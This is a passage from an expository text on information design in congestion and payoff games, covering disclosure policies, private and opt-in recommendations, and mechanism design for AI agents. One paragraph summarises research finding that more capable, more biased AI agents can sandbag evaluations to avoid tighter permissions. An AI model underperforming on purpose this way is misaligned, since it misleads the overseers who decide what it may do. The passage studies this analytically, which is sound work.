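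| Game | Full disclosure | Best public policy | Best private policy | Best opt-in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden shortcut | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Three roads | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Four roads | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 |

### Hiding a shortcut from everyone

Half the agents start in a western town and half in an eastern one, and all want to reach the same destination. The western road takes $x$ hours and the eastern road always takes one hour. Two connecting roads lead from the eastern town to the western one. One takes no time and the other takes two hours, and the state determines which is which.

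Under full disclosure, the eastern agents use the free connection to join the western road. As in Pigou's example, all the agents end up there and every trip takes an hour. Under secrecy, an eastern agent that picked a connection at random would spend an hour on average reaching the western road and another half hour on it. Its own road takes only 60 minutes, so it stays there. The western agents then need only 30 minutes, and the average trip takes 45 minutes.

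Secrecy harms nobody in this game, since the eastern agents take an hour under either policy. It works because an eastern agent that guessed wrong would face a two-hour connection. If the bad connection took less than an hour, some eastern agents would guess, and the average would rise above 45 minutes. An operator is in the same position if some of its agents depend on a shared server while others have a slower one of their own, and only the operator knows which of two gateways to the shared server is working.

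### Informing half of the agents

In the next game, all agents start in the same place and choose among three roads. One always takes an hour. Of the other two, one takes $x$ hours and the other takes two hours, but only the operator knows which is which.

No public message helps. Suppose that after some message everyone believes, with probability $q\ge 1/2$, that the left road is the good one. The right road then takes at least $2q$ hours on average, which is no better than the safe road. The left road takes

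$$q\,x+2(1-q)$$

hours on average, so agents move onto it until this equals one hour, which happens at $x=2-1/q$. That is nobody at $q=1/2$ and everybody at $q=1$. A more informative message draws more agents onto the good road, and the extra congestion uses up the whole benefit. The average stays at an hour for every value of $q$, so full disclosure, secrecy and everything in between cost the same.

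Suppose the operator tells a randomly chosen half of the agents which road is good and tells the others nothing. Each informed agent takes the good road and arrives in 30 minutes, since the safe road takes 60 minutes and the bad road takes 120. An uninformed agent that picks the left or right road takes 30 minutes if it guesses correctly and 120 if it doesn't, an average of 75, so it chooses the safe road instead. The agents therefore split evenly between the good road and the safe road, which is the first-best outcome.

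The incentives still hold if the operator informs a fraction $f$ of the crowd other than one half. The average trip then takes $f^2+1-f$ hours, which is about 46 minutes at 40% or 60% and about 50 at 20% or 80%. The best fraction is larger when congestion is steeper. Nachbar and Xu replace $x$ by $x^{\alpha}$ to obtain every other value of the price of anarchy, and the best fraction becomes $(1/(\alpha+1))^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=10$ this is 79%, and informing that share cuts the average trip from 60 minutes to 17.

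No agent in the three-road game has a longer trip than under full disclosure. But an uninformed agent could halve its trip by learning the state, so the policy fails if agents share what they have heard (see "What changes when agents cannot check the operator's word"). The policy also fails if agents have a competing source of information. In *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2017) consider two traffic apps, one of which deliberately withholds some information from its customers. Each customer would gain by switching to an app that reveals more, but all of them would lose if everyone switched, and the whole industry could end up disclosing everything.

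### Recommendations that agents accept in advance

Under an ordinary private policy, an agent decides whether to obey after it has heard the recommendation and drawn its conclusions about the state. Under an opt-in policy it commits itself beforehand, and if it refuses, it has only its prior belief to go on. Let $c_i$ be agent $i$'s cost. Joining is worthwhile if, for every action $a_i'$ it could take on its own,

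$$\sum_{\omega,\,a} p(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,c_i(a,\omega)\;\le\;\sum_{\omega,\,a} p(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,c_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega).$$

Obedience imposes a separate inequality for each recommendation the agent might hear. The opt-in condition adds these inequalities up over all recommendations, so attractive recommendations can offset an unattractive one, and any obedient policy also satisfies the opt-in condition.

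The four-road game shows what this is worth. Travel times, in hours, are:

| Road | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $x$ |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | $x$ | 2 |

In the first-best outcome for state 1, half the crowd takes C and half takes D. However, no agent will obey a recommendation to take C. If there is any chance that the state is 1, D is quicker on average, because it takes less than an hour whenever some agents are on C, and in state 2 both roads take two hours. If the agent is certain that the state is 2, it prefers A. The same reasoning rules out B. That leaves A and D. In each state one of them takes $x$ hours and the other takes two, so the best the operator can do is send everyone to the one that takes $x$. Full disclosure gives the same result, and every trip takes an hour.

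With an opt-in policy, the operator can randomly assign half of the agents to the road that takes $x$ hours and the other half to the road that takes one hour. An agent that joins expects a trip of 45 minutes. An agent that refuses must choose without knowing the state. On A or D, its trip takes two hours half the time and 30 minutes otherwise, an average of 75 minutes. On B or C, it averages 90 minutes. All agents therefore join, and the operator reaches the first-best.

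An agent that has joined and is sent to C would gain by switching, since it now knows that D would take half as long. The policy therefore works only if agents cannot back out. A scheduler that places jobs itself meets this requirement, because an agent may hand its job to the scheduler or pick a server on its own, but it cannot move the job after seeing where the scheduler put it.

Agents join an opt-in policy because those that refuse don't learn the state. On Pigou's original roads, where there is no state to hide, an opt-in policy that puts a fraction $x$ of agents on the congestible road offers an average trip of $x^2+1-x$ hours. An agent that refuses can take that road every time and travel for $x$ hours. Joining is worthwhile only if $x^2+1-x\le x$, or $(1-x)^2\le 0$, so $x$ has to be 1 and the policy improves nothing. In the four-road game too, agents that could look up the state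 after refusing would travel for 30 minutes and have no reason to join.

### Payoff games, and gains that come from selecting an equilibrium

The same results hold for games in which agents earn payoffs, but Nachbar and Xu need new examples for these games. They can't just convert travel times into payoffs by reversing the sign and adding a constant, partly because that changes the ratios.

One of their games can be read as a joint project that two agents each decide whether to join. If both join, one earns 3 and the other 1, and the state determines which. If only one joins, it earns 1 and the other earns 1.1. If neither joins, each earns 0.9. Under full disclosure, the agent that would earn 1 from the joint project declines in order to earn 1.1, and the total is 2.1. Under secrecy, each expects to earn 2 if both join, so both do, and the total is 4. The gain factor is about 1.9, which equals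 the cap. Each policy leaves only one equilibrium, so the operator achieves this gain by changing what the agents want to do.

A second payoff game works differently. Two robbers are in a vault with a pile of cash and two safes, one of which is empty. Each can carry away cash worth 0.5. The full safe holds a gold bar worth 0.6 and a fragile crystal worth 1. One robber picks locks. The other uses explosives, which would destroy the crystal, but is the only one able to carry it. If the lock-picker opens the safe, the explosives expert can collect the crystal on the way out. If both go for the same safe, they get in each other's way and leave with nothing. The leader of the heist, who takes a share of the total, knows which safe is full. Once the robbers know it too, neither gains by trying the empty safe, and these are their payoffs, with the lock-picker's first:

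| | Expert takes cash | Expert blows up the full safe |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-picker takes cash | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Lock-picker opens the full safe | 0.6, 1 | 0, 0 |

Full disclosure has three equilibria. In the first, the lock-picker opens the safe while the expert takes cash, for a total of 1.6. In the second, they do the reverse, for a total of 1.1. In the third, both choose at random. The lock-picker goes for the safe one time in eleven and the expert one time in six, and the total averages about 1.05. The first-best total is 1.6, so the price of anarchy is about 0.65 and the cap on the gain factor is about 1.53.

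Nachbar and Xu prove that public messages cannot raise the total in the worst equilibrium above 1.05. If the robbers think neither safe has more than a 5/6 chance of being the full one, both take cash and the total is only 1.

The leader does better by telling only the lock-picker. The expert then doesn't know which safe is full, and taking cash is its best choice whatever the lock-picker does. If the lock-picker opens the full safe, for instance, the expert is certain to get the crystal by taking cash, but gets it only half the time by picking a safe at random, because it may pick the one the lock-picker opens. The lock-picker can work this out, so it opens the full safe, which yields 0.6 instead of 0.5. The total is 1.6, and this is the only equilibrium.

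Yet the outcome worth 1.6 was already an equilibrium under full disclosure, so the private message's entire gain comes from removing the two worse equilibria. As with the two servers, the gain disappears if the agents would have settled on the best equilibrium anyway. Keeping the expert ignorant guarantees that equilibrium, while the simpler approach of announcing which safe is full and suggesting who should open it leaves the worse ones in place.

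Some messages provide only coordination, as with Roughgarden's six identical servers. Cianfanelli (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, gives the example of a traffic light, which lets one driver go and stops the other but reveals nothing about the road.

An operator cannot achieve this kind of gain in routing games with a large crowd. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) study large games with a convex potential, which include routing games where travel times rise with traffic. They show that when agents know the state, recommendations can only produce a random mixture of existing equilibria, so the operator's influence comes entirely from what agents do not know. They also prove that when the state is uncertain, the operator can fully implement any outcome that obedience allows, meaning it can choose messages whose equilibria all lead to that outcome. An operator that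 routes a large crowd can therefore worry less about bad equilibria than one that manages two agents.

### How close ordinary routing problems come to the cap

*On the role of signaling in mitigation of road-traffic congestion* (Massicot, 2019) compares full disclosure, secrecy, public messages and personal recommendations in pairs. The worst-case ratio for each pair is always 1, infinity or the price of anarchy. These ratios describe the most extreme network for each pair. A proof that a bound is tight shows that some games reach it, but not how common those games are, so studies of particular networks give a better idea of what an operator can expect.

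*Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* (Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim, 2015) begins with an example in which secrecy helps. Each of two parallel roads takes $x$ hours when clear, where $x$ is the share of drivers using it, and one hour after an accident. Suppose each road has independently had an accident with probability one half. If drivers know nothing, they split evenly, which gives the lowest possible average travel time in every state, and the average trip takes 45 minutes. If they know everything and exactly one road is clear, they all choose it and take an hour. Full disclosure therefore raises the overall average to 52.5 minutes, so secrecy has a gain factor of 7/6. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* proves that full disclosure is the best public policy on parallel roads, but its theorem assumes that the state changes only the fixed part of each travel time. The theorem does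 not apply here because an accident also changes how a road's travel time responds to traffic.

A small change removes the entire gain. Suppose that one road takes $x$ hours and the other, slow road always takes half an hour, and that agents consider the left road equally likely to be either one. The first-best sends a quarter of them to the congestible road, for an average of 26.25 minutes. Three quarters of the recommendations are then for the slow road, so an agent told to go left concludes that left is probably slow, and goes right. The only recommendations that agents will follow split them evenly, which takes 30 minutes on average, the same as full disclosure. Private messages therefore achieve no gain here, although the price of anarchy would allow a gain factor of 8/7.

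Vasserman and colleagues prove that this is as bad as it gets for two parallel roads with affine travel times. The best recommendations always come within a factor of 8/7 of the first-best, whereas full disclosure can cost 4/3 of it. The figure of 8/7 measures the inefficiency that remains, so it has to be turned around to say something about the gain: when full disclosure does cost 4/3 of the first-best, recommendations must improve on it by a factor of at least 7/6. For $m$ parallel roads the bound is

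$$\frac{4m}{3m+1},$$

which is 1.2 for three roads and about 1.29 for ten, and approaches 4/3 as $m$ grows. With arbitrary travel times that never fall as traffic rises, the bound is $m$, while the price of anarchy has no limit at all. Recommendations therefore offer the strongest guarantee when there are few options and congestion is steep. The same model also describes a manager who knows how difficult each task is and assigns tasks to machines or teams.

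In one of the two networks that Das and colleagues work through, a motorway takes no time when it is clear and 60 minutes during construction, while a side road takes 20 minutes plus 120 minutes times the share of drivers on it. With any public message, the average trip takes 30 minutes. The first-best average is about 28.3 minutes, with one sixth of the drivers moved to the side road during construction. Private recommendations achieve this because drivers do better by following them. A driver sent to the side road infers that there is construction, and takes 40 minutes instead of 60. A driver sent to the motorway expects about 27 minutes there and 29 on the side road. This is the largest gain the cap allows, but it is only a factor of 18/17, or about 1.06.

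Their other network is a version of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down. Each of the two routes has one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes $\omega$ hours times the share of drivers on it. A bridge that takes no time to cross lets drivers use both congestible stretches and skip the fixed ones. The factor $\omega$ is 1 on light days and 1.75 on heavy days, with equal probability. Trips average 2 hours under every public message. The first-best leaves the bridge empty and averages about 1.69 hours. The best private recommendations average 1.90 hours, which closes about 30% of the gap.

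To reach an average of 1.90 hours, the operator has to make heavy days worse so that drivers will follow its recommendations. It wants to keep drivers off the bridge on light days, when they most want to use it. They comply only if a recommendation to avoid the bridge usually means a heavy day, when avoiding it saves them time. To make that saving large enough, the operator sends 23% of drivers over the bridge on heavy days, when only 14% would use it under full disclosure. The average trip then takes 2.09 hours instead of 2 on heavy days, but the average on light days falls to 1.72.

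Whether recommendations can reach the first-best depends on how uncertain the agents are. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, derive an exact condition for reaching it in a class of networks with affine travel times where the first-best uses every route. They also prove that full disclosure and secrecy give the same average travel time if the state shifts only the fixed travel times and agents use every route under both policies. In their two-road example, where $x$ is a road's share of the traffic, one road takes $2+x$ hours and the other takes either $1.8+x+d$ or $1.8+x-d$ hours, with equal probability. Full disclosure and secrecy both average 2.4 hours, and the first-best averages $2.395-d^2/8$ hours.

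The first-best assigns more drivers to the steady road than would choose it themselves, and that road takes 0.1 hours longer on average. A driver follows a recommendation to take it only if the recommendation is strong enough evidence that the other road is slow. Putting the first-best into the obedience condition shows that this requires $d\ge 0.6$. Even at $d=0.8$, the largest value in the example, the gain factor is only 1.04, so an operator can achieve the first-best and still gain little.

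These calculations assume that agents respond correctly to whatever they know, but people need time to learn how. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment in which informing every participant was counterproductive at first. After participants adjusted, informing some or all of them led to more efficient outcomes than informing nobody. An operator that compares policies during the first few rounds may therefore choose one that it would reject later.

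## When the alternative is telling agents nothing

An operator that gives each agent only its own instructions starts from secrecy, and the price of anarchy does not limit what it can gain by telling the agents more. Nachbar and Xu show this with a single agent that chooses among $n$ actions. There are $n$ equally likely states, and in each state one action has a payoff of 1 and the others have a payoff of 0. An agent that knows the state gets 1, which is the first-best, so the price of anarchy is 1 in every state. An agent that knows nothing must guess, so it gets $1/n$ on average. Full disclosure therefore has a gain factor of $n$ over secrecy, which is 50 if the agent has to find the one working tool among 50.

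The proof of the cap fails here because it assumes that agents know the state and play an equilibrium of that state's game. Under secrecy, they play an equilibrium of an average of the possible games, and their actions may be poor in every one. The gain over secrecy still cannot exceed the cost under secrecy divided by the expected first-best cost, but no general theorem guarantees that this ratio is small.

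The same happens with a crowd of agents. Massicot and Langbort (2018) prove in *On the comparative performance of information provision policies in network routing games* that inefficiency on uncertain roads may have no upper limit unless drivers receive information. According to Nachbar and Xu, one of the games in that paper has affine travel times and a price of anarchy of 4/3 in every state, yet public messages improve on telling drivers nothing by an unlimited factor.

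A small change to the four-road game described earlier has the same effect. In that game, two of the roads take two hours each, and only the operator knows which two. If those roads take $M$ hours instead, trips still take an hour under full disclosure and 45 minutes in the first-best. Under secrecy, drivers split evenly between the two roads that might take $x$ hours. Their trips take $M$ hours half the time and 30 minutes otherwise, so the average is $M/2+1/4$ hours. That is 75 minutes when $M$ is 2 and more than ten hours when $M$ is 20.

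The cost under secrecy can thus be any multiple of the cost under full disclosure, while the cost under full disclosure is at most $r$ times the cost under secrecy, where $r$ is again the largest price of anarchy among the states. An operator that must choose between the two without analysing its game risks less by telling its agents everything.

If the operator already uses the better of full disclosure and secrecy, the cap of $r$ still applies, because full disclosure is one of its options. Nachbar and Xu conclude that a lower cap would be very hard to prove, even for crowds on roads with affine travel times. In that setting, finding a public policy that always comes within a factor below 4/3 of the best one is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If the better of full disclosure and secrecy always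 came within a factor of 1.3, say, then computing both and picking the better one would be such a method. Nachbar and Xu's argument in fact implies that no lower cap exists unless P = NP, because the method would work even if nobody had proved that it does.

### Not knowing about the other agents

In these examples the agents do not know what their own actions will achieve. Often, though, an agent knows that well enough and lacks only facts about the others, such as where they are going or what they value. Keeping those facts secret does much less damage, provided that the agents' types are statistically independent, meaning that an agent can infer nothing about the others' types from its own.

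Roughgarden proved that smoothness bounds then hold without any loss. The ordinary smoothness argument compares each agent's equilibrium action with its part in the first-best. Under secrecy an agent cannot play that part, because it depends on types the agent does not know. The agent could instead draw imaginary types for the other agents from the prior, work out the first-best for this imaginary group, and play its own part in that. In equilibrium, switching to this action would not lower its expected cost.

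If types are independent, the imaginary types have the same distribution as the real ones, whatever the agent's own type is. The agent's expected cost therefore stays the same if the two sets of types swap roles, so that the agent plays its part in the first-best for the real group while the others act on the imaginary types. After the swap, the parts played by the different agents fit together into one real first-best. Let $t$ and $s$ be two lists of types, let $c^*(t)$ be the first-best actions for $t$, and let $a$ be any actions that are possible for agents with types $s$. Roughgarden's stronger definition of smoothness requires

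$$\sum_i C_i\big(t_i;\,c_i^*(t),a_{-i}\big)\;\le\;\lambda\,C\big(t;c^*(t)\big)+\mu\,C(s;a).$$

The ordinary definition covers only the case where $s$ and $t$ are the same. In the proof, $a$ is what agents with types $s$ do in equilibrium. The last term averages to $\mu$ times the expected equilibrium cost over all types, and rearranging gives the usual bound of $\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

For affine congestion games, the bound is again 5/2. Suppose that several delivery agents each know their own starting point and destination, and how every road responds to traffic, but not where the others are going. If their trips are independent, the expected total travel time under secrecy is at most 5/2 times the expected first-best, so no disclosure policy can improve on secrecy by more than that factor.

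The theorem requires that other agents affect an agent's cost only through their actions. This excludes many facts that an operator might know about one agent and that another agent would want to know. For example, a counterparty's reliability directly affects what an agent gets from cooperating, so an agent that does not know that reliability does not know its own payoffs.

In *The power of mediators*, Fujii (2025) proves the corresponding result for valid utility games, in which agents jointly cover something with diminishing returns. If types are independent, every equilibrium when agents are told nothing about each other achieves at least half of the expected first-best. Telling the agents about each other can therefore at most double welfare, the same limit as for the gain over full disclosure.

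### Why correlated types are worse

Roughgarden also gives an example in which types are correlated and the bound of 5/2 fails. With 100 agents, there are 110 servers, and a job takes as many minutes as there are jobs on its server. Each agent can use eleven servers, ten that are open to everybody and one that is open to that agent alone. The agent knows which eleven it can use, but not which one is its own.

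If every agent used its own server, each job would take one minute, for a total of 100. But an agent can't tell its own server from the ten shared ones, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose at random among the eleven. The shared servers then get crowded, an average job takes about 9.2 minutes, and the total is about 918. With $n$ agents and $\sqrt n$ shared servers, the ratio of the equilibrium total to the best total grows like $\sqrt n$. The argument with imaginary types fails because each agent would imagine a different set of shared servers, so their actions together would not form any real first-best.

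If the operator tells each agent which server is its own, the agent can finish there in one minute regardless of what the others do, so every equilibrium totals 100 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 in every state, even though disclosure has a gain factor of 9.2 over secrecy. Under secrecy, the agents knew exactly how every server worked and lacked only the knowledge of who else could use it.

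The loss in such cases can occur even when agents are not self-interested. Fujii uses the strategy representability gap to measure the part that comes from ignorance alone. This measure assumes that the agents will follow any plan the operator gives them in advance, but that each can act only on its own type. The gap is the expected welfare of the best such plan divided by the expected first-best welfare. A value of 1 means that the agents lose nothing by lacking information about each other, and a low value means that even perfectly cooperative agents would do badly without it.

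Fujii's example of a low value can be pictured as a search by 100 research agents. Each has a numbered list of ten leads and time to follow one. Nine of the leads appear under the same numbers on every list, and the remaining lead is unique to each agent. If all the agents followed their unique leads, they would make 100 different discoveries, but an agent cannot tell from its own list which lead is unique. Whatever plan the agents agree on, each picks its unique lead at most one time in ten on average. Those picks yield at most ten discoveries on average, and the shared leads add at most ten more, so the best plan achieves at most 20% of the first-best.

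The agents lack only one piece of information, a number between one and ten. An operator that has seen every list can announce that number publicly. Any agent that then follows its unique lead earns at least 1, because the group would lose that discovery without the agent. Every equilibrium therefore reaches 100 discoveries, at least five times as many as the agents could have found under secrecy.

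The example shows that the gap can be as low as $2/\sqrt n$ for $n$ agents with correlated types. Fujii proves that in these games it never falls below about $0.28/\sqrt n$, and that every equilibrium under secrecy gets at least half the welfare of the best plan. So the guarantee under secrecy is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the possible gain from disclosure is of order $\sqrt n$. This is not very informative for small teams. With four agents, $2/\sqrt n$ equals 1, so the example shows no loss.

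With independent types, the gap is never below $1-1/e$, or about 63%. The extreme case again resembles a search, with $n$ agents and $n$ sources, where each agent can reach a small random selection of the sources and search one of them. An operator that knows which sources each agent can reach can almost always assign every source to someone. Agents that know only their own selections choose independently, as if dropping $n$ balls into $n$ boxes at random, and leave a fraction $1/e$ of the sources unsearched.

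Correlation does no harm when an agent's part in the first-best depends only on its own type. Roughgarden's example is the auction that search engines have used to sell advertising slots, in which the highest bidder gets the best slot, the next gets the second best, and each pays the bid just below its own. If every bidder bids half of what a click is worth to it, which it can do without knowing anything about its rivals, the bids are in the same order as the values and the slots go where they create the most welfare. As long as nobody bids above its value, every equilibrium achieves at least 34% of the first-best however the values are correlated, so information about rivals can raise welfare by a factor of at most 2.9.

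### When the operator has to ask

So far the operator has known every agent's type. But a customer may give its agent a goal or price limit that the operator never sees. The operator must then ask the agent, which may lie to influence what the operator tells the others.

Suppose each agent reports a type and then receives a recommendation. Let $\pi(a\mid t)$ be the probability of recommending the actions $a$ when the reported types are $t$. Honest and obedient behaviour is an equilibrium if, for each agent $i$ with true type $t_i$, every possible report $t_i'$ and every rule $\phi$ for replacing the recommended action by another,

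$$\sum_{t_{-i},\,a} p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\pi(a\mid t_i,t_{-i})\,u_i(t_i;a)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i},\,a} p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\pi(a\mid t_i',t_{-i})\,u_i\big(t_i;\phi(a_i),a_{-i}\big).$$

Setting $t_i'=t_i$ gives the obedience condition. The other cases cover agents that lie about their type, whether or not they then obey the recommendation. For example, an agent might report a false type because the resulting recommendation reveals more about the other agents, and then take a different action from the one recommended. If the operator can verify the reports, only obedience matters, as if it had known the types from the start.

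Fujii compares these situations. The table shows the share of the expected first-best that each one guarantees when types are independent. The right-hand column is for basic utility games, which are valid utility games where each agent earns exactly what the group would lose without it.

| | Worst equilibrium, valid utility games | Best equilibrium, basic utility games |
|---|---|---|
| Agents know only their own types and get no advice | 50% | 63% |
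| Operator asks for types but cannot check them | 50% | Between 63% and 80% |
| Operator knows the types or can check them | Between 32% and 44% | 100% |

In a basic utility game, an agent that changes its action changes its own payoff and the group's welfare by the same amount. The first-best is therefore an equilibrium when everybody knows all the types. An operator that knows all the types can recommend the first-best action to each agent, and no agent has a reason to refuse. Under secrecy, agents know only their own types, and the best plan based on that knowledge is an equilibrium for the same reason. The 37% of welfare that agents can lose in their best equilibrium under secrecy is therefore due entirely to ignorance. An operator that can check reports recovers all of it, which raises welfare by a factor of up to 1.58. Such an operator also achieves 100% of the first-best when types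 are correlated, where secrecy can lose far more.

Fujii's proof of the 80% limit can be pictured as another search, this time with two agents. A large source is worth 2, a medium one 1, and a small one almost nothing. The first agent can search only one source, which is equally likely to be the large or the small one, and only that agent knows which. The second agent can search either the medium source or both the large and small ones. Each agent is rewarded for what it finds and the other does not.

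The operator wants to send the second agent to the medium source when the first has the large one, and to the large and small sources when the first has the small one. The total is then about 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, an average of 2.5. But the first agent earns nothing if the second searches the same source, so it always wants the second on the medium source and would claim to have the large one in either case. The operator learns nothing from this claim, so it has nothing to tell the second agent, which narrowly prefers the large and small sources. The total is always about 2, or 80% of the first-best.

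Disclosure alone can't solve this problem, but a tiny reward can. If the operator rewards the first agent for reporting that it has the small source, and the reward is worth slightly more than that source, honesty becomes the agent's best choice in both cases. It would also work to test the agent by asking it to fetch a document from the large source, which an agent with access only to the small one cannot do.

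In the table's left-hand column, where the operator can check agents' reports, the guarantee in the worst equilibrium drops below 50%. In Fujii's example, half the agents are each stuck with one randomly placed item, and the other half can pick any item and take the credit for it. The operator should send the free agents to items that nobody holds. A badly designed policy could instead send each of them to an item that a stuck agent already holds, and they would have no reason to disobey, because they cannot tell which items are unclaimed. Welfare then falls to 44% of the first-best. This could not happen if the operator had to rely on reports it couldn't check, because a stuck agent could name a different item to get rid of its competitor.

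### Claims that agents can hide but not fake

Partial verification, the case between full verification and none, fits AI agents particularly well. An agent that can write working code can prove it or pretend that it can't, but an agent without the skill can't pretend to have it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry. In the theory, an agent's type includes its goals, the actions it can take, what it believes and what it can find out. An agent may claim to be another type only if it could pass every test that the other type could pass.

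Whether such tests help depends on whether agents want to overstate or understate their abilities. Bergemann and colleagues consider an operator that evaluates an agent and decides which actions to permit, without knowing the agent's abilities or its bias, meaning how far its preferred action lies from the operator's. If more capable agents are less biased, the operator does as well as if it knew both. It can grant wider permissions to agents that demonstrate more ability, because the more biased agents cannot fake that ability. If more capable agents are more biased, the operator would like to restrict them more tightly, but they can avoid this by underperforming in the evaluation, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The evaluation then doesn't help, and the best policy is to give every agent the same set of permissions.

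Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends this framework to several agents whose types change over time. Agents report confidentially, and each privately receives a recommended action for every signal it might later observe. The operator publicly announces what each agent is permitted to do, which can reveal something about the agents' reports. Tian proves a revelation principle for this setting: under conditions that preserve what each agent knows and can claim, any outcome the operator can reach through some exchange of messages can also be reached when agents report honestly, within the limits of what they can claim, and then follow their recommendations. As with the earlier versions, the result shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't guarantee that the agents will play it.

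Because the relationship continues, the operator can also reward honesty now with wider permissions later. In this framework, more informative monitoring never hurts an operator that can discard information it does not want to use. Publishing everything the operator learns can still be a mistake, because it changes what agents expect to be allowed to do later, and so how they report and act now.

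Correlation between types, which made secrecy so harmful, helps an operator that has to ask agents for their types. Suppose that each of two agents has a high or a low type, and that their types match 80% of the time. The operator can treat a report of "high" as a prediction that the other agent is high with probability 0.8, and a report of "low" as a prediction of 0.2. It deducts the squared error of this prediction from the agent's reward. If the other agent is honest, a high agent expects to lose 0.16 by telling the truth and 0.52 by lying. If lying would otherwise gain the agent $g$, the operator can deter the lie by multiplying the penalty by more than $g/0.36$. This would not work with independent types, because one agent's type would give no information about the other's.

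Bergemann and colleagues show that an operator can achieve much more if it can offer unlimited rewards at no loss to itself, as may be true of the reward signal used to train a model. The operator can then bring about any outcome the agents can carry out, provided that agents of different types hold sufficiently different beliefs about one another. They present this result as a benchmark. It requires the operator to know how each type's beliefs about the others differ, and they acknowledge that present AI agents may not have such sophisticated beliefs.

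Tian identifies a limit when types vary continuously, as price limits do. A lie of size $\delta$ can gain the agent an amount proportional to $\delta$, but because it shifts the implied prediction only slightly, the penalty is proportional to $\delta^2$. A small enough lie therefore still benefits the agent, however large the multiplier. Agents that report honestly may also ignore the operator's advice, so an operator that cannot observe their later actions needs a separate incentive for them to follow it.

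## When the operator wants something other than the agents' welfare

A marketplace may care most about its commission, and a delivery company may have to keep its agents out of residential streets. For operators with aims like these, the price of anarchy no longer caps the gain over full disclosure, even with only one agent.

As in the earlier example, an operator wants an agent always to cooperate with its counterparty. The agent gets 1 if it refuses. If it cooperates, it gets $1/t$ when the counterparty is reliable and 0 otherwise, so it cooperates when it thinks the counterparty is reliable with probability at least $t$. Its prior probability that the counterparty is reliable, $p$, is below $t$. Under full disclosure it cooperates only with reliable counterparties, which happens with probability $p$. The operator's best policy is again to recommend every reliable counterparty, plus enough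 unreliable ones that only a fraction $t$ of those recommended are reliable. The agent then cooperates with probability $p/t$, so the gain factor is $1/t$. In the earlier example $t$ was 0.5, and cooperation doubled from 30% to 60%.

The gain factor grows without limit as $t$ falls. If a reliable counterparty yields a payoff of 20, $t$ is 0.05 and the gain factor is 20. Cooperation then rises from 1% to 20% with a prior of 1%, and from 4.9% to 98% with a prior of 4.9%. Yet the price of anarchy is 1, because a single agent that knows the state always gets the highest payoff available. The operator's gain also leaves the agent worse off. With the 1% prior, the agent's average payoff falls from 1.19 under full disclosure to 1.00 under the operator's policy.

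The same thing happens with several agents. In Bergemann and Morris's investment game, full disclosure already gives the two firms their first-best outcome, since both invest in good conditions and neither does in bad ones. A government that wants investment for its own sake can still raise it by a factor of 1.55 when the firms do not affect each other, and by 1.72 when each firm's investment helps the other.

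Many operators care about both their agents and something else. Suppose the first operator's objective is the agent's payoff plus a bonus $\lambda$ for each act of cooperation. When the agent cooperates with an unreliable counterparty, its payoff falls by 1 and the operator receives the bonus $\lambda$, so full disclosure is optimal for any $\lambda$ below 1 and the persuasive policy is optimal above 1. With $t=0.05$ and a 1% prior, the gain factor is 1.16 at $\lambda=2$, 2.3 at $\lambda=10$ and 9.6 at $\lambda=100$. A small conflict of interest may leave the optimal policy unchanged, but a large one restores much of the factor of 20.

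### A cap for other objectives

The proof of the cap compares full disclosure with an outcome that no policy can beat, and this works for any objective that is never negative. Let $V^*(\omega)$ be the highest value of the operator's objective in state $\omega$, and $V_{\text{eq}}(\omega)$ its value in the equilibrium that is worst for the operator when everyone knows the state. Then

$$\frac{V(\pi)}{V(\text{full disclosure})}\;\le\;\frac{\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,V^*(\omega)}{\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,V_{\text{eq}}(\omega)}\;\le\;\max_\omega\frac{V^*(\omega)}{V_{\text{eq}}(\omega)} .$$

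The number on the right is hard to find. Theorems that give 4/3 or 5/2 are about welfare, and *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (Hartline, Hoy and Taggart, 2014) explains why welfare is easier to bound than other objectives. Welfare is a sum, and each agent tries to improve one term of it. Smoothness proofs begin with the condition that no agent can gain by switching, and add it up over all agents to get a statement about the total. An agent's payments are subtracted from its payoff, so the same addition gives little information about revenue, and harm to outsiders does not enter the agents' payoffs at all.

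The largest ratio is also infinite if full disclosure yields nothing in some state where another outcome would yield something. In the cooperation example, the agent never cooperates with a counterparty it knows to be unreliable, so the ratio for that state is $1/0$. The averaged version in the middle is still finite, at $1/p$. With a 1% prior, it allows a gain factor of 100. This is five times the true figure because it doesn't account for whether the agent would follow the recommendations.

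When the operator wants to minimize a cost, it can gain by an infinite factor if the lowest possible cost is zero. Suppose the operator wants to limit how often a delivery agent disturbs residents by taking a shortcut through their street. The shortcut saves 10 minutes if a bridge is open and adds 30 if it is closed, and both are equally likely. Under full disclosure, the agent takes the shortcut on half its trips. Under secrecy, it expects the shortcut to add 10 minutes on average, so it always stays on the main road. Secrecy therefore reduces the disturbance to zero, which is an infinite factor, and lengthens the agent's trips by an average of 5 minutes.

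The welfare bounds still limit the operator's gain if its objective is roughly proportional to welfare. If the objective always lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ times welfare, no policy has a gain factor above $(\beta/\alpha)\,r$, where $r$ is the welfare cap. A marketplace whose commission is always between 5% and 10% of the value its agents create can therefore raise its commission income by a factor of at most $2r$. If the commission is always exactly 10%, the cap is $r$.

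### Finding the exact gain

With one agent, the operator does not need a bound, because it can calculate the gain exactly. Let $v(\mu)$ be the operator's expected payoff when the agent holds belief $\mu$ and acts on it. A disclosure policy splits the prior into posteriors $\mu_k$ that occur with probabilities $w_k$ and average to the prior. The best the operator can do is therefore

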